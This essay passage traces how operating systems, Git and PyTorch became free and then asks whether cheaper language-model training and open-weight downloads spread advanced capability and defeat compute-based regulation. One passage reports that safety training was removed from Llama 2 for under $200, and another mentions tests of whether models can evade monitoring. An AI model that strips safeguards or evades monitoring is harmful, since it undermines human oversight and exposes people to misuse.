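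Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor in Amsterdam, responded by writing a Unix-like system with none of AT&T's code. Minix ran on an IBM PC, which a student could buy for $1,565, and it appeared in 1987 together with a textbook. The source code ran to about 54,000 lines, including more than 60 small utilities. Tanenbaum (1987), in *UNIX clone with SOURCE CODE available now*, put the work at roughly 8,000 hours over five years, or about four man-years. (Tanenbaum later remembered working on it only in the evenings and at weekends. At 31 hours a week, those must have been long evenings.)

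Users demanded more features, and Tanenbaum turned many of them down, because a bigger system would have needed hardware that students couldn't afford.

MIT started an operating systems course in 2002 using Lions's 25-year-old commentary on Unix. According to MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*, students doubted the point of studying an obsolete system, language and machine. In 2006 the teachers replaced the old system with xv6, a small modern rewrite of the version Lions had described. MIT gives xv6 away, and dozens of universities have used it.

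Students in the MIT course in autumn 2026 had nine programming assignments between 9 September and 4 December. They wrote small utilities, added system calls, changed how the kernel manages memory, wrote a driver for a network card, made the kernel run better on multiple processors, and extended the file system.

MIT's *Lab: Copy-on-Write Fork for xv6* shows the level of the assignments. Unix starts a new program by first copying an existing one. Copying all its memory is slow and often wasteful, since the new program may replace that memory at once. Students change the kernel so that both copies share the same memory, which is marked as read-only. When either copy tries to write to a shared block, the processor interrupts it and the kernel makes a private copy of only that block. The kernel must also count how many programs still use each block, so that it doesn't free one too early. This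 tracking is fairly easy in xv6 but can be difficult to get right in production kernels.

The students extend a working kernel of 6,657 lines rather than writing one from scratch. In MIT's earlier course, students built most of a second system, called JOS, but they started from skeleton code, as MIT's *6.828* shows. *eXpOS* (2020) describes a course in which students do write a complete kernel, in about 3,000 lines of assembly code. The teachers invented a simplified computer for it to run on, because writing a kernel for real hardware would be too much work alongside other courses. *eXpOS* also cites an earlier project so daunting that 36% of the class dropped out on the day the teacher announced it.

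Even a tiny kernel is hard to make fully reliable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to write a machine-checked proof that xv6 behaves correctly. They found 11 bugs, some of which could crash it, even though students and teachers at many universities had been reading the code for years. The proof took 102 days and runs to about 1.6 million lines, 240 times the length of the kernel. It covers what the system may do but doesn't guarantee, for example, that every program keeps making progress.

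| System | Labour | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OS/360, 1966 | About 5,000 man-years | |
| Unix, 1970s | Under two man-years by 1974 | 12,500 lines of C in 1977 |
| Minix, 1987 | About four man-years | 54,000 lines with utilities |
| Kernel on the *eXpOS* course | Part of one course | About 3,000 lines of assembly |
| xv6, 2026 | Small teaching team since 2006 | 6,657 lines |
| Linux, 2014 | Thousands of contributors since 1991 | About 15 million lines |

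### Linux became free to copy, not cheap to make

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, bought a PC in January 1991 largely to run and study Minix. In August he told other Minix users that he was writing a free operating system, "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu". GNU, an older project, had already produced free tools, including the compiler GCC, but had not finished a kernel.

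Linux benefited from a lawsuit over a more mature free version of Unix from Berkeley. In 1992, AT&T sued the university and a company that sold the system, and the case lasted until 1994. Tanenbaum thinks Linux might never have caught on if the case had not delayed the Berkeley system.

The licence mattered too. Since 1992 Torvalds has released Linux under GNU's General Public License, which lets anyone use, copy and change the program. People who distribute a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. A company can sell Linux, but it can't turn other people's work into a closed product.

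Volunteers now write only a small part of the Linux kernel. According to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report on kernel development, developers known to be unpaid made 8.2% of the changes. Intel's employees made 13.1%, and employees of Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, made 7.2%. IBM, Samsung, Google and AMD also contributed. In later counts by the news site LWN, the same kinds of companies contributed the most.

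Several people have estimated what it would cost to write the kernel again. In 2004 David Wheeler counted 4.3 million lines and used a standard formula based on past commercial projects:

person-months = 4.65 × (thousands of lines)^1.12

This gives about 4,500 person-years, or $612 million at $135,000 a year for each programmer, including overheads. A similar study by the Linux Foundation in 2008 estimated $1.4 billion for the kernel and $10.8 billion for a complete system with thousands of other programs. Monmouth University's *Operating Systems Lecture Notes* (2014) put Linux at about 15 million lines. By Wheeler's formula, that much code would take 18,400 person-years and cost $2.5 billion at 2004 wages.

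These numbers are rough. Most of the code consists of drivers for particular devices, and a new kernel wouldn't need all of them. But 4,500 person-years is close to the 5,000 that OS/360 took IBM, so the work of producing a full-size operating system hadn't shrunk much in forty years. Many companies now shared that work, and each received the whole product, including Intel, which made about an eighth of the changes.

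### Git

Programmers on a large project need a record of every change and a way to combine their work. From 2002 the Linux developers used BitKeeper, a commercial program that its owner let them use for free. The owner withdrew free access in 2005, after one developer wrote a tool that could connect to BitKeeper's servers. Torvalds then wrote a replacement, Git, and within days it was storing its own source code. Junio Hamano took over as its maintainer that summer.

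Git combines two people's work by comparing both versions with the last version they had in common. If only one person changed a line, Git keeps that change, but if both changed it in different ways, someone has to choose between them. Every user also has a complete copy of the project's history, so anyone can start an experimental version without asking permission or connecting to a central server.

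Torvalds had no reason to charge for Git. The Linux project needed a tool that nobody could take away again, and other users would help improve it. Git was also fast, and it spread further once GitHub, a company founded in 2008, offered free hosting for public projects. BitKeeper's owner made BitKeeper free and open in 2016, long after most people had lost interest in it. By 2022, 94% of the developers in a survey by Stack Overflow, a programming website, said they used Git.

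People still make money from the services around Git. Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018.

### PyTorch

PyTorch is the program that most researchers use to build and train neural networks. A small team at Facebook, now Meta, released it in 2017. It saves a student from having to work out by hand how each parameter affects the error:

```
w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
loss = (w * 3 - 9) ** 2
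loss.backward()
print(w.grad)        # -18
```

Here the model has one parameter, w, and the correct answer for an input of 3 is 9. PyTorch records each operation as it runs, then works backward through them to calculate how the loss changes with w. The result is −18, so increasing w a little would reduce the loss. The same command works for a model with two billion parameters. Stanford expects students to know PyTorch well before they start its language-model course.

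PyTorch's main rival, Google's TensorFlow, was also free, so price can't explain why PyTorch won. Early versions of TensorFlow made programmers describe a whole calculation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to find. PyTorch ran each line immediately, like an ordinary Python program. In 2019 Horace He counted the papers that named either tool at major conferences. Of these, 69% at the main computer vision conference used PyTorch, as did more than 75% at two language conferences.

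Meta sells advertising and needed PyTorch for its own work anyway. Giving it away brought Meta outside improvements and new employees who already knew the tool, and chip makers adapted their products to it. In 2022 Meta handed control to a foundation whose founding members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, AMD and NVIDIA, which all sell chips or computing time to PyTorch users.

### Why companies pay for free software

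Products that people use together, such as a server and its operating system, are complements. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other or pay more for it. In a 2002 essay, the programmer Joel Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". They want those complements to be cheap and available from many sellers.

Suppose a server costs $600 to build and is useless without an operating system. Suppose also that 1,000 customers would buy the pair for $1,000, and 1,500 would buy it for $800.

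| | Another company sells the system for $200 | Free system, same server price | Free system, dearer server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the server | $800 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Combined price | $1,000 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Server maker's profit | $200,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |

A free operating system can double the server maker's profit. The company could therefore spend up to $200,000 on programmers who work on the free system without being worse off. This works only if the company has some protection from competitors. If ten companies sell the same server, they will undercut each other until most of the benefit goes to customers.

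Companies have reasons to contribute to Linux even though competitors who contribute nothing can use it too. A chip maker needs Linux to run well on its own chips, and nobody else will do that work. A company that keeps its changes private also has to fit them into every new release by itself.

Minix is a small example of the same mechanism. Tanenbaum recalls that the publisher sold the disks for about what they cost to make because it expected the low price to sell more books.

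### Will language models follow Linux?

In *The Commoditization of LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, software engineer Dhiren Navani argues that language models may become commodities. Customers can switch models easily because all of them take instructions in English, whereas changing databases means moving data and rewriting programs. Large companies don't want to depend on a few suppliers, so they invest in their own models, and the differences between models shrink. Open models such as Llama let many companies offer the same service, as Linux let many companies sell similar servers.

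The economics of complements supports part of this. NVIDIA gains from free models because people need chips to run them. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for releasing Llama, pointing out that Meta's business didn't depend on selling access to models. But a free model competes with companies that make their money by selling access to models of the same quality. The post also concedes that switching will become harder once models retain information about their customers, and the purchasing data described earlier suggest that buyers don't yet treat models as interchangeable.

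There are further differences between a model and an operating system.

A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can change the faulty lines and leave the rest alone. A language model is harder to repair this way because its knowledge is spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes. Researchers can make some precise changes. In 2022, Kevin Meng and others altered one table of numbers in a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Akshat Gupta and others found in 2024 that as such edits accumulate, a model gradually forgets other things and then suddenly breaks down. Developers therefore usually repair a model with more training, as the team behind the Tamil model Agaram did.

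Git can merge two people's changes to a program because each line has a fixed place and meaning. Two language models that started training from different random numbers may store the same knowledge in different places. If one model detects plurals where the other detects the past tense, averaging their numbers produces a part that does neither reliably.

Averaging can work for models that share a starting point, such as the late versions of Puro-2B. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI went further with FlexOlmo, in which different groups start from a common public model, train separate modules on their own text, and then join the modules together. Contributors can combine their work this way only if they agree on the starting point in advance and can each pay for training, whereas someone fixing a bug in Linux needs only a laptop.

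**Sponsors.** In July 2025, a year after defending open models, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but not its largest of that year, Qwen3-Max. In August 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. If a company stops releasing models, people can keep using the ones they have already downloaded, but those become outdated.

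The Linux developers lost free use of BitKeeper when its sponsor changed its mind, but they had a working replacement within weeks because one good programmer could write it. Nobody can replace a large model family that way, so if its sponsor withdrew, users would have to wait for another company with a reason to pay for a new one.

The sponsor problem seems the most serious of the three, because researchers have at least partial answers to the other two. The supply of strong free models depends on a few companies' business plans. Linux, by contrast, has many sponsors working on the same kernel, so it can lose one without much harm.

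### The recipe is the source code

An open-recipe model is a better counterpart to Linux than an open-weight model, because downloading an open-weight model is like receiving a finished program without its source code. Nanochat's contributors, for example, propose changes to its code, and Karpathy can merge them line by line.

The comparison fails when it comes to rebuilding. In 1977, Ritchie could compile the whole Unix system from source in just over nine minutes. Rebuilding nanochat takes 1.65 hours and about $40, and better open-recipe models can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The essay *Deep Learning and the Entry Barrier to Software Development* compares large language models to a program whose source code is public but which only giant companies can afford to compile. It laments the change, because free tools had let anyone with a $120 laptop learn to program and build a product.

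That is too pessimistic about basic models, since a class can now afford to train, or "compile", one at GPT-2's level. It is accurate for large models, but it leaves out the people who only want to use a model. Most people who have Linux got it by copying it, often without noticing. Android runs on the Linux kernel, so billions of people use it, and very few of them could write a system call. The courses at MIT and elsewhere had almost nothing to do with Linux reaching those people. If language models spread in the same way, most people will download one or use a service, and it won't matter to them whether a university class can train its own.

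Teaching did matter in one case, though. Tanenbaum finds it inconceivable that Linux would exist without Minix, a teaching system, because Torvalds learned from its source code. Torvalds could then start a serious system on the same PC he had used to study Minix, and what he mainly needed was time. By contrast, a student who has learned everything they can from nanochat still needs millions of dollars' worth of computing to train a large model.

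## Does cheap training of basic models spread advanced capability?

Cheap training spreads advanced capability, but slowly. A class can now train roughly what the leading companies could train six years ago, but those companies have used the same savings to build better models. Copying spreads it much faster. In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

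### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys a number of operations, depending on hardware prices, and those operations produce a certain performance, depending on training methods:

performance = f_methods(f_hardware(dollars))

As both functions improve, a given performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum of money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. In their example of falling costs, training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

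Suppose that a class has $5,000, a company has $500 million, and training becomes ten times cheaper for both.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class with $5,000 | A $5,000 model | A model that used to cost $50,000 |
| Company with $500 million | A $500 million model | A model that would have cost $5 billion |

The class can now train a model it couldn't afford before, but the company still has 100,000 times as much computing power and can train a model that nobody could afford before.

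The 2020 scaling law suggests that ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. If the class starts with a loss of 4.00, the company starts with 2.25, and the improvement lowers these to 3.57 and 2.00. The gap narrows a little, but the company's loss is still 56% of the class's. It is hard to say what this gap means in practice because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, loss improves smoothly while abilities may appear abruptly, so a slightly lower loss could bring a completely new ability.

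The company's advantage disappears on tasks where there is little room left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely helps with that task. A class that trains a model good enough for such a task has caught up permanently. But in direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, even a slight lead can be very valuable.

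The example favors the class by assuming that the company's budget stays the same and that both use the same methods. Large companies have been raising their spending, and they keep their best methods secret, including whatever caused the recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining. Many of the biggest savings also grow with the size of the training run.

### The two cost curves

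GPT-2 was close to the frontier when it came out in 2019, so the cost of a leading model and the cost of matching GPT-2 started at the same point.

| Year | Cost of a leading model | Cost of matching GPT-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, about $43,000 | $43,000 | 1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, at least $4.6 million | about $16,000 | 280 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, about $40 million | about $1,800 | 22,000 |
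| 2026 | Most expensive run, perhaps $400 million | $73 | 5 million |

The costs for leading models are rough estimates made by different methods. The GPT-3 figure is a cloud price cited by Pilz and colleagues, and the GPT-4 figure is a 2024 estimate of hardware and energy costs by Ben Cottier and others. The $400 million figure is based on the assumption that the most expensive run cost ten times as much as GPT-4. The middle two costs of matching GPT-2 are interpolated, assuming a steady fall from 2019 to Karpathy's $672 run in July 2024.

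Cottier and others found that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The tenfold rise since GPT-4 means that the cost has slightly more than doubled each year. The cost of matching GPT-2 has been falling at about the same rate.

Some frontier models may be cheaper to train than outsiders assumed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100s at $3 an hour and 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $210 million. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a frontier model in early 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least 25 times as much as most of these Claude models. Anthropic attributes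 the difference to better training methods.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), suspects that Anthropic's strongest models are exceptions that used more compute, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Claude Fable 5. At the same prices, that would cost about $630 million.

A class with about $10,000 is now more years behind the frontier than it used to be. On the curve in the table, the class could have matched GPT-2 in early 2021, two years after its release. Beating GPT-3 on exams and short programs with a similar budget took about six years, and even then the cheaper model did not beat it on common sense. The projections for GPT-4 give a wait of around eight years. The class's models keep improving, but each new frontier model initially cost much more to train than the last.

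### Student chips and billion-dollar factories

Chip-making is a good historical test because universities began teaching it while its factories became some of the most expensive buildings in the world.

A factory makes chips by shining light through patterned plates, called masks, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The masks are expensive, but one wafer has room for hundreds of chips. In a shared run, many designers put their circuits side by side on the same masks and split the cost. In a hypothetical $40,000 run with 80 designs, each designer would pay $500.

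Lynn Conway of Xerox used this approach in a chip-design course at MIT in autumn 1978, with simplified design rules she had developed with Carver Mead of Caltech. A year later, 124 designers at a dozen universities sent in 82 projects over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and got finished chips back in about a month. In 1981 the University of Southern California turned shared runs into a permanent service, MOSIS, with money from the US military's research agency. MOSIS later offered universities its smallest slots for around $500. Tiny Tapeout, which started in 2022, sells places on shared runs to students and hobbyists for a few hundred dollars or less.

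Chip factories, by contrast, became more expensive. A new one cost about $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1996. If the cost rose at a steady rate, it was about $150 million when MOSIS opened. A leading factory now costs around $20 billion or more. In 2025 the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC put its planned investment in Arizona at $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. About two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips in 2001, and only three can today.

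Forty-five years of cheap student chips did not produce more leading chip makers, but they did produce some excellent designs. Jim Clark of Stanford put a graphics chip on the 1979 run and then founded Silicon Graphics to sell computers based on it. Students at Berkeley designed RISC I, a processor with a deliberately small set of instructions, which influenced commercial chips for years. A small team with a good idea could compete because the shared runs used factories not far behind the best of the time.

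This has become harder. Tiny Tapeout's first runs used a manufacturing process that was state of the art around 2001. Universities can use newer processes, but they cost much more.

Language-model courses have no equivalent of the shared wafer. Eighty chip designs can share a wafer because each needs only a small area, and a small chip made in a good factory works as well as a large one. Eighty students who share a large computer must either train one model together or train 80 small models, none of which will be close to the frontier. Students can still test a new training method on small models, as Berkeley's students tested a new kind of processor, but they may need a large company to find out whether it works on large ones.

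### Why a cheap pretrained model isn't a small frontier model

Training at course scale is mostly pretraining, but much of the capability of current frontier models is added after pretraining. In his December post, Kaplan compared the pretraining losses that OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. The figures below are from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*.

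| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. If Anthropic's scale matches the original index, where the frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, that gap equals about 16 months of progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3.

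The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close because they measure the model before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI probably built all three on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. With enough problems, the model learns to write out long solutions, check them and try something else when they fail. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

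Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The two models' scores are not fully comparable. Radar Digital notes that they come from tests with different settings, and o3 also does far more computing for each answer.

Ivanov found similar results for open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which measured the pretraining loss of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining. The result was nearly the same whether loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture.

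A class can't expect to get a small version of o3 by adding reinforcement learning to a GPT-2-grade model, because the method strengthens solutions that the model already finds some of the time. In 16 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds one time in four will have about four successes to learn from, while a model that succeeds one time in a million will almost certainly have none.

### What reinforcement learning costs

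The few public figures vary widely. DeepSeek said in 2025 that turning its V3 model into R1, a reasoning model, cost about $294,000 in computing, or about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for V3's training run. The same year, xAI presented a chart in which Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that training compute at this stage rose tenfold and that results were still improving, but it gives no price.

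Reinforcement learning uses computing wastefully because it provides so little feedback. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, while reinforcement learning may have it write 10,000 tokens and then score only whether the final answer was right. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that learning this way therefore takes much more computing than pretraining. Better methods can reduce the waste, for example by choosing problems of the right difficulty, but an agent that works for hours on one task still gets very little feedback for the computing it uses.

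The price of reaching a given result has fallen sharply, mainly because small models can learn from the answers of larger ones. DeepSeek tested this on a model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, after DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on solutions written by its larger model, R1.

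In February 2025 a group led from Berkeley spent about $4,500 on reinforcement learning for DeepScaleR, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. It solved 43% of the AIME problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview had five months earlier. A class could afford that, but DeepScaleR started from a model that Alibaba had pretrained and DeepSeek had then trained on R1's solutions. The $4,500 covered only the last step of training, after other companies had spent millions on the earlier ones.

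### Downloading a model

Anyone who wants advanced capability can skip most of these costs by downloading an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate how far these models lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

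These estimates probably understate the lag, because developers can tune a model for popular benchmarks and the comparison leaves out the stronger models that the leading companies use internally. But even if the true lag is a year, a class can download a model far sooner than it could afford to train an equally good one.

Running a large model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a fast university connection can download in a couple of hours. A machine with eight B200s has enough memory for them and rents for about $64 an hour at November's median price. A class of 60 could use it for a four-hour session for about $4 per student.

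OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025, to run on a computer with 16 GB of memory. It is much better at mathematics and programming than any model a class could train from scratch for $10,000.

Users can also change a downloaded model cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen and others used one GPU and less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, on which Meta had spent millions of dollars. Cheap post-training of existing models therefore spreads advanced capability, including dangerous capability, more than cheap pretraining does.

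People who download Kimi can adapt it but usually can't afford to train its successor, so they still depend on the companies that release new models.

### Can rules based on training compute keep up?

The European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act normally treat a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its developer must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. On the H100s used for the earlier estimates, 10²³ FLOP costs about $210,000 and 10²⁵ about $21 million. The best version of Puro-2B used a sixth of the lower threshold, so a course is unlikely to reach that threshold soon.

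Critics object that a fixed compute threshold catches less as methods improve. The table applies three rates of improvement to a capability that took exactly 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. The slowest is the rate for small GPT-2-grade runs, and the other two are the ends of the range Barnett cites.

| Fall per year | Compute needed in 2026 | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.1 million |
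| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | $780,000 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | $97 |

The 60-fold rate can't have held for three years. If it had, matching a model at the 2023 threshold would now take only slightly more compute than nanochat's January run, which produced a model only slightly better than GPT-2. The threefold rate is believable, since Magic says it matched a much newer pretrained model for about $500,000. At that rate, a developer could now train a model as good as one at the 2023 threshold with 27 times less compute, and the model would no longer be presumed risky under the Act.

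Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. The Commission can do this, and it can also classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less compute. But a lower threshold covers more developers, many of them small, and international monitoring would have to cover smaller groups of chips. Barnett argues that the approach would eventually become infeasible, for instance if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

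Pilz and colleagues defend rules aimed at the largest runs on different grounds. The companies that spend the most will usually be the first to encounter a new danger, so governments can learn about it while few others can reproduce it. The companies can also use their models to prepare. For example, they could find security holes in software before others can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues claim only that this works for a time, and warn that in biology an attacker may keep the advantage even when the defender has a better model.

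Whether that plan works depends on how much time governments have to prepare. If capability spread only through training, they might have years before a group with $10,000 could reproduce a dangerous model. With open weights they may have only months, and no training threshold can detect a download. Barnett points out that once a dangerous model was public, governments would have to monitor the much smaller machines that can run it, which would be far harder than monitoring training.

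Anthropic's disclosure adds to the doubts about compute as a measure. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below it. The law can still cover Anthropic if any of its models exceeds the threshold. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that a model like the first Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the latest methods.

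Other measures have problems too. Pachocki wants companies to compare pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Ivanov calculates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. Faisal reports that Kaplan prefers to combine a score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more relevant to the danger, but a regulator can apply them only after somebody has trained the model, whereas a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts.

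The EU's higher threshold therefore still seems useful for deciding which new models need careful testing before release. Lowering it every year to cover every model as good as GPT-4 would achieve little, because people can already download better ones.
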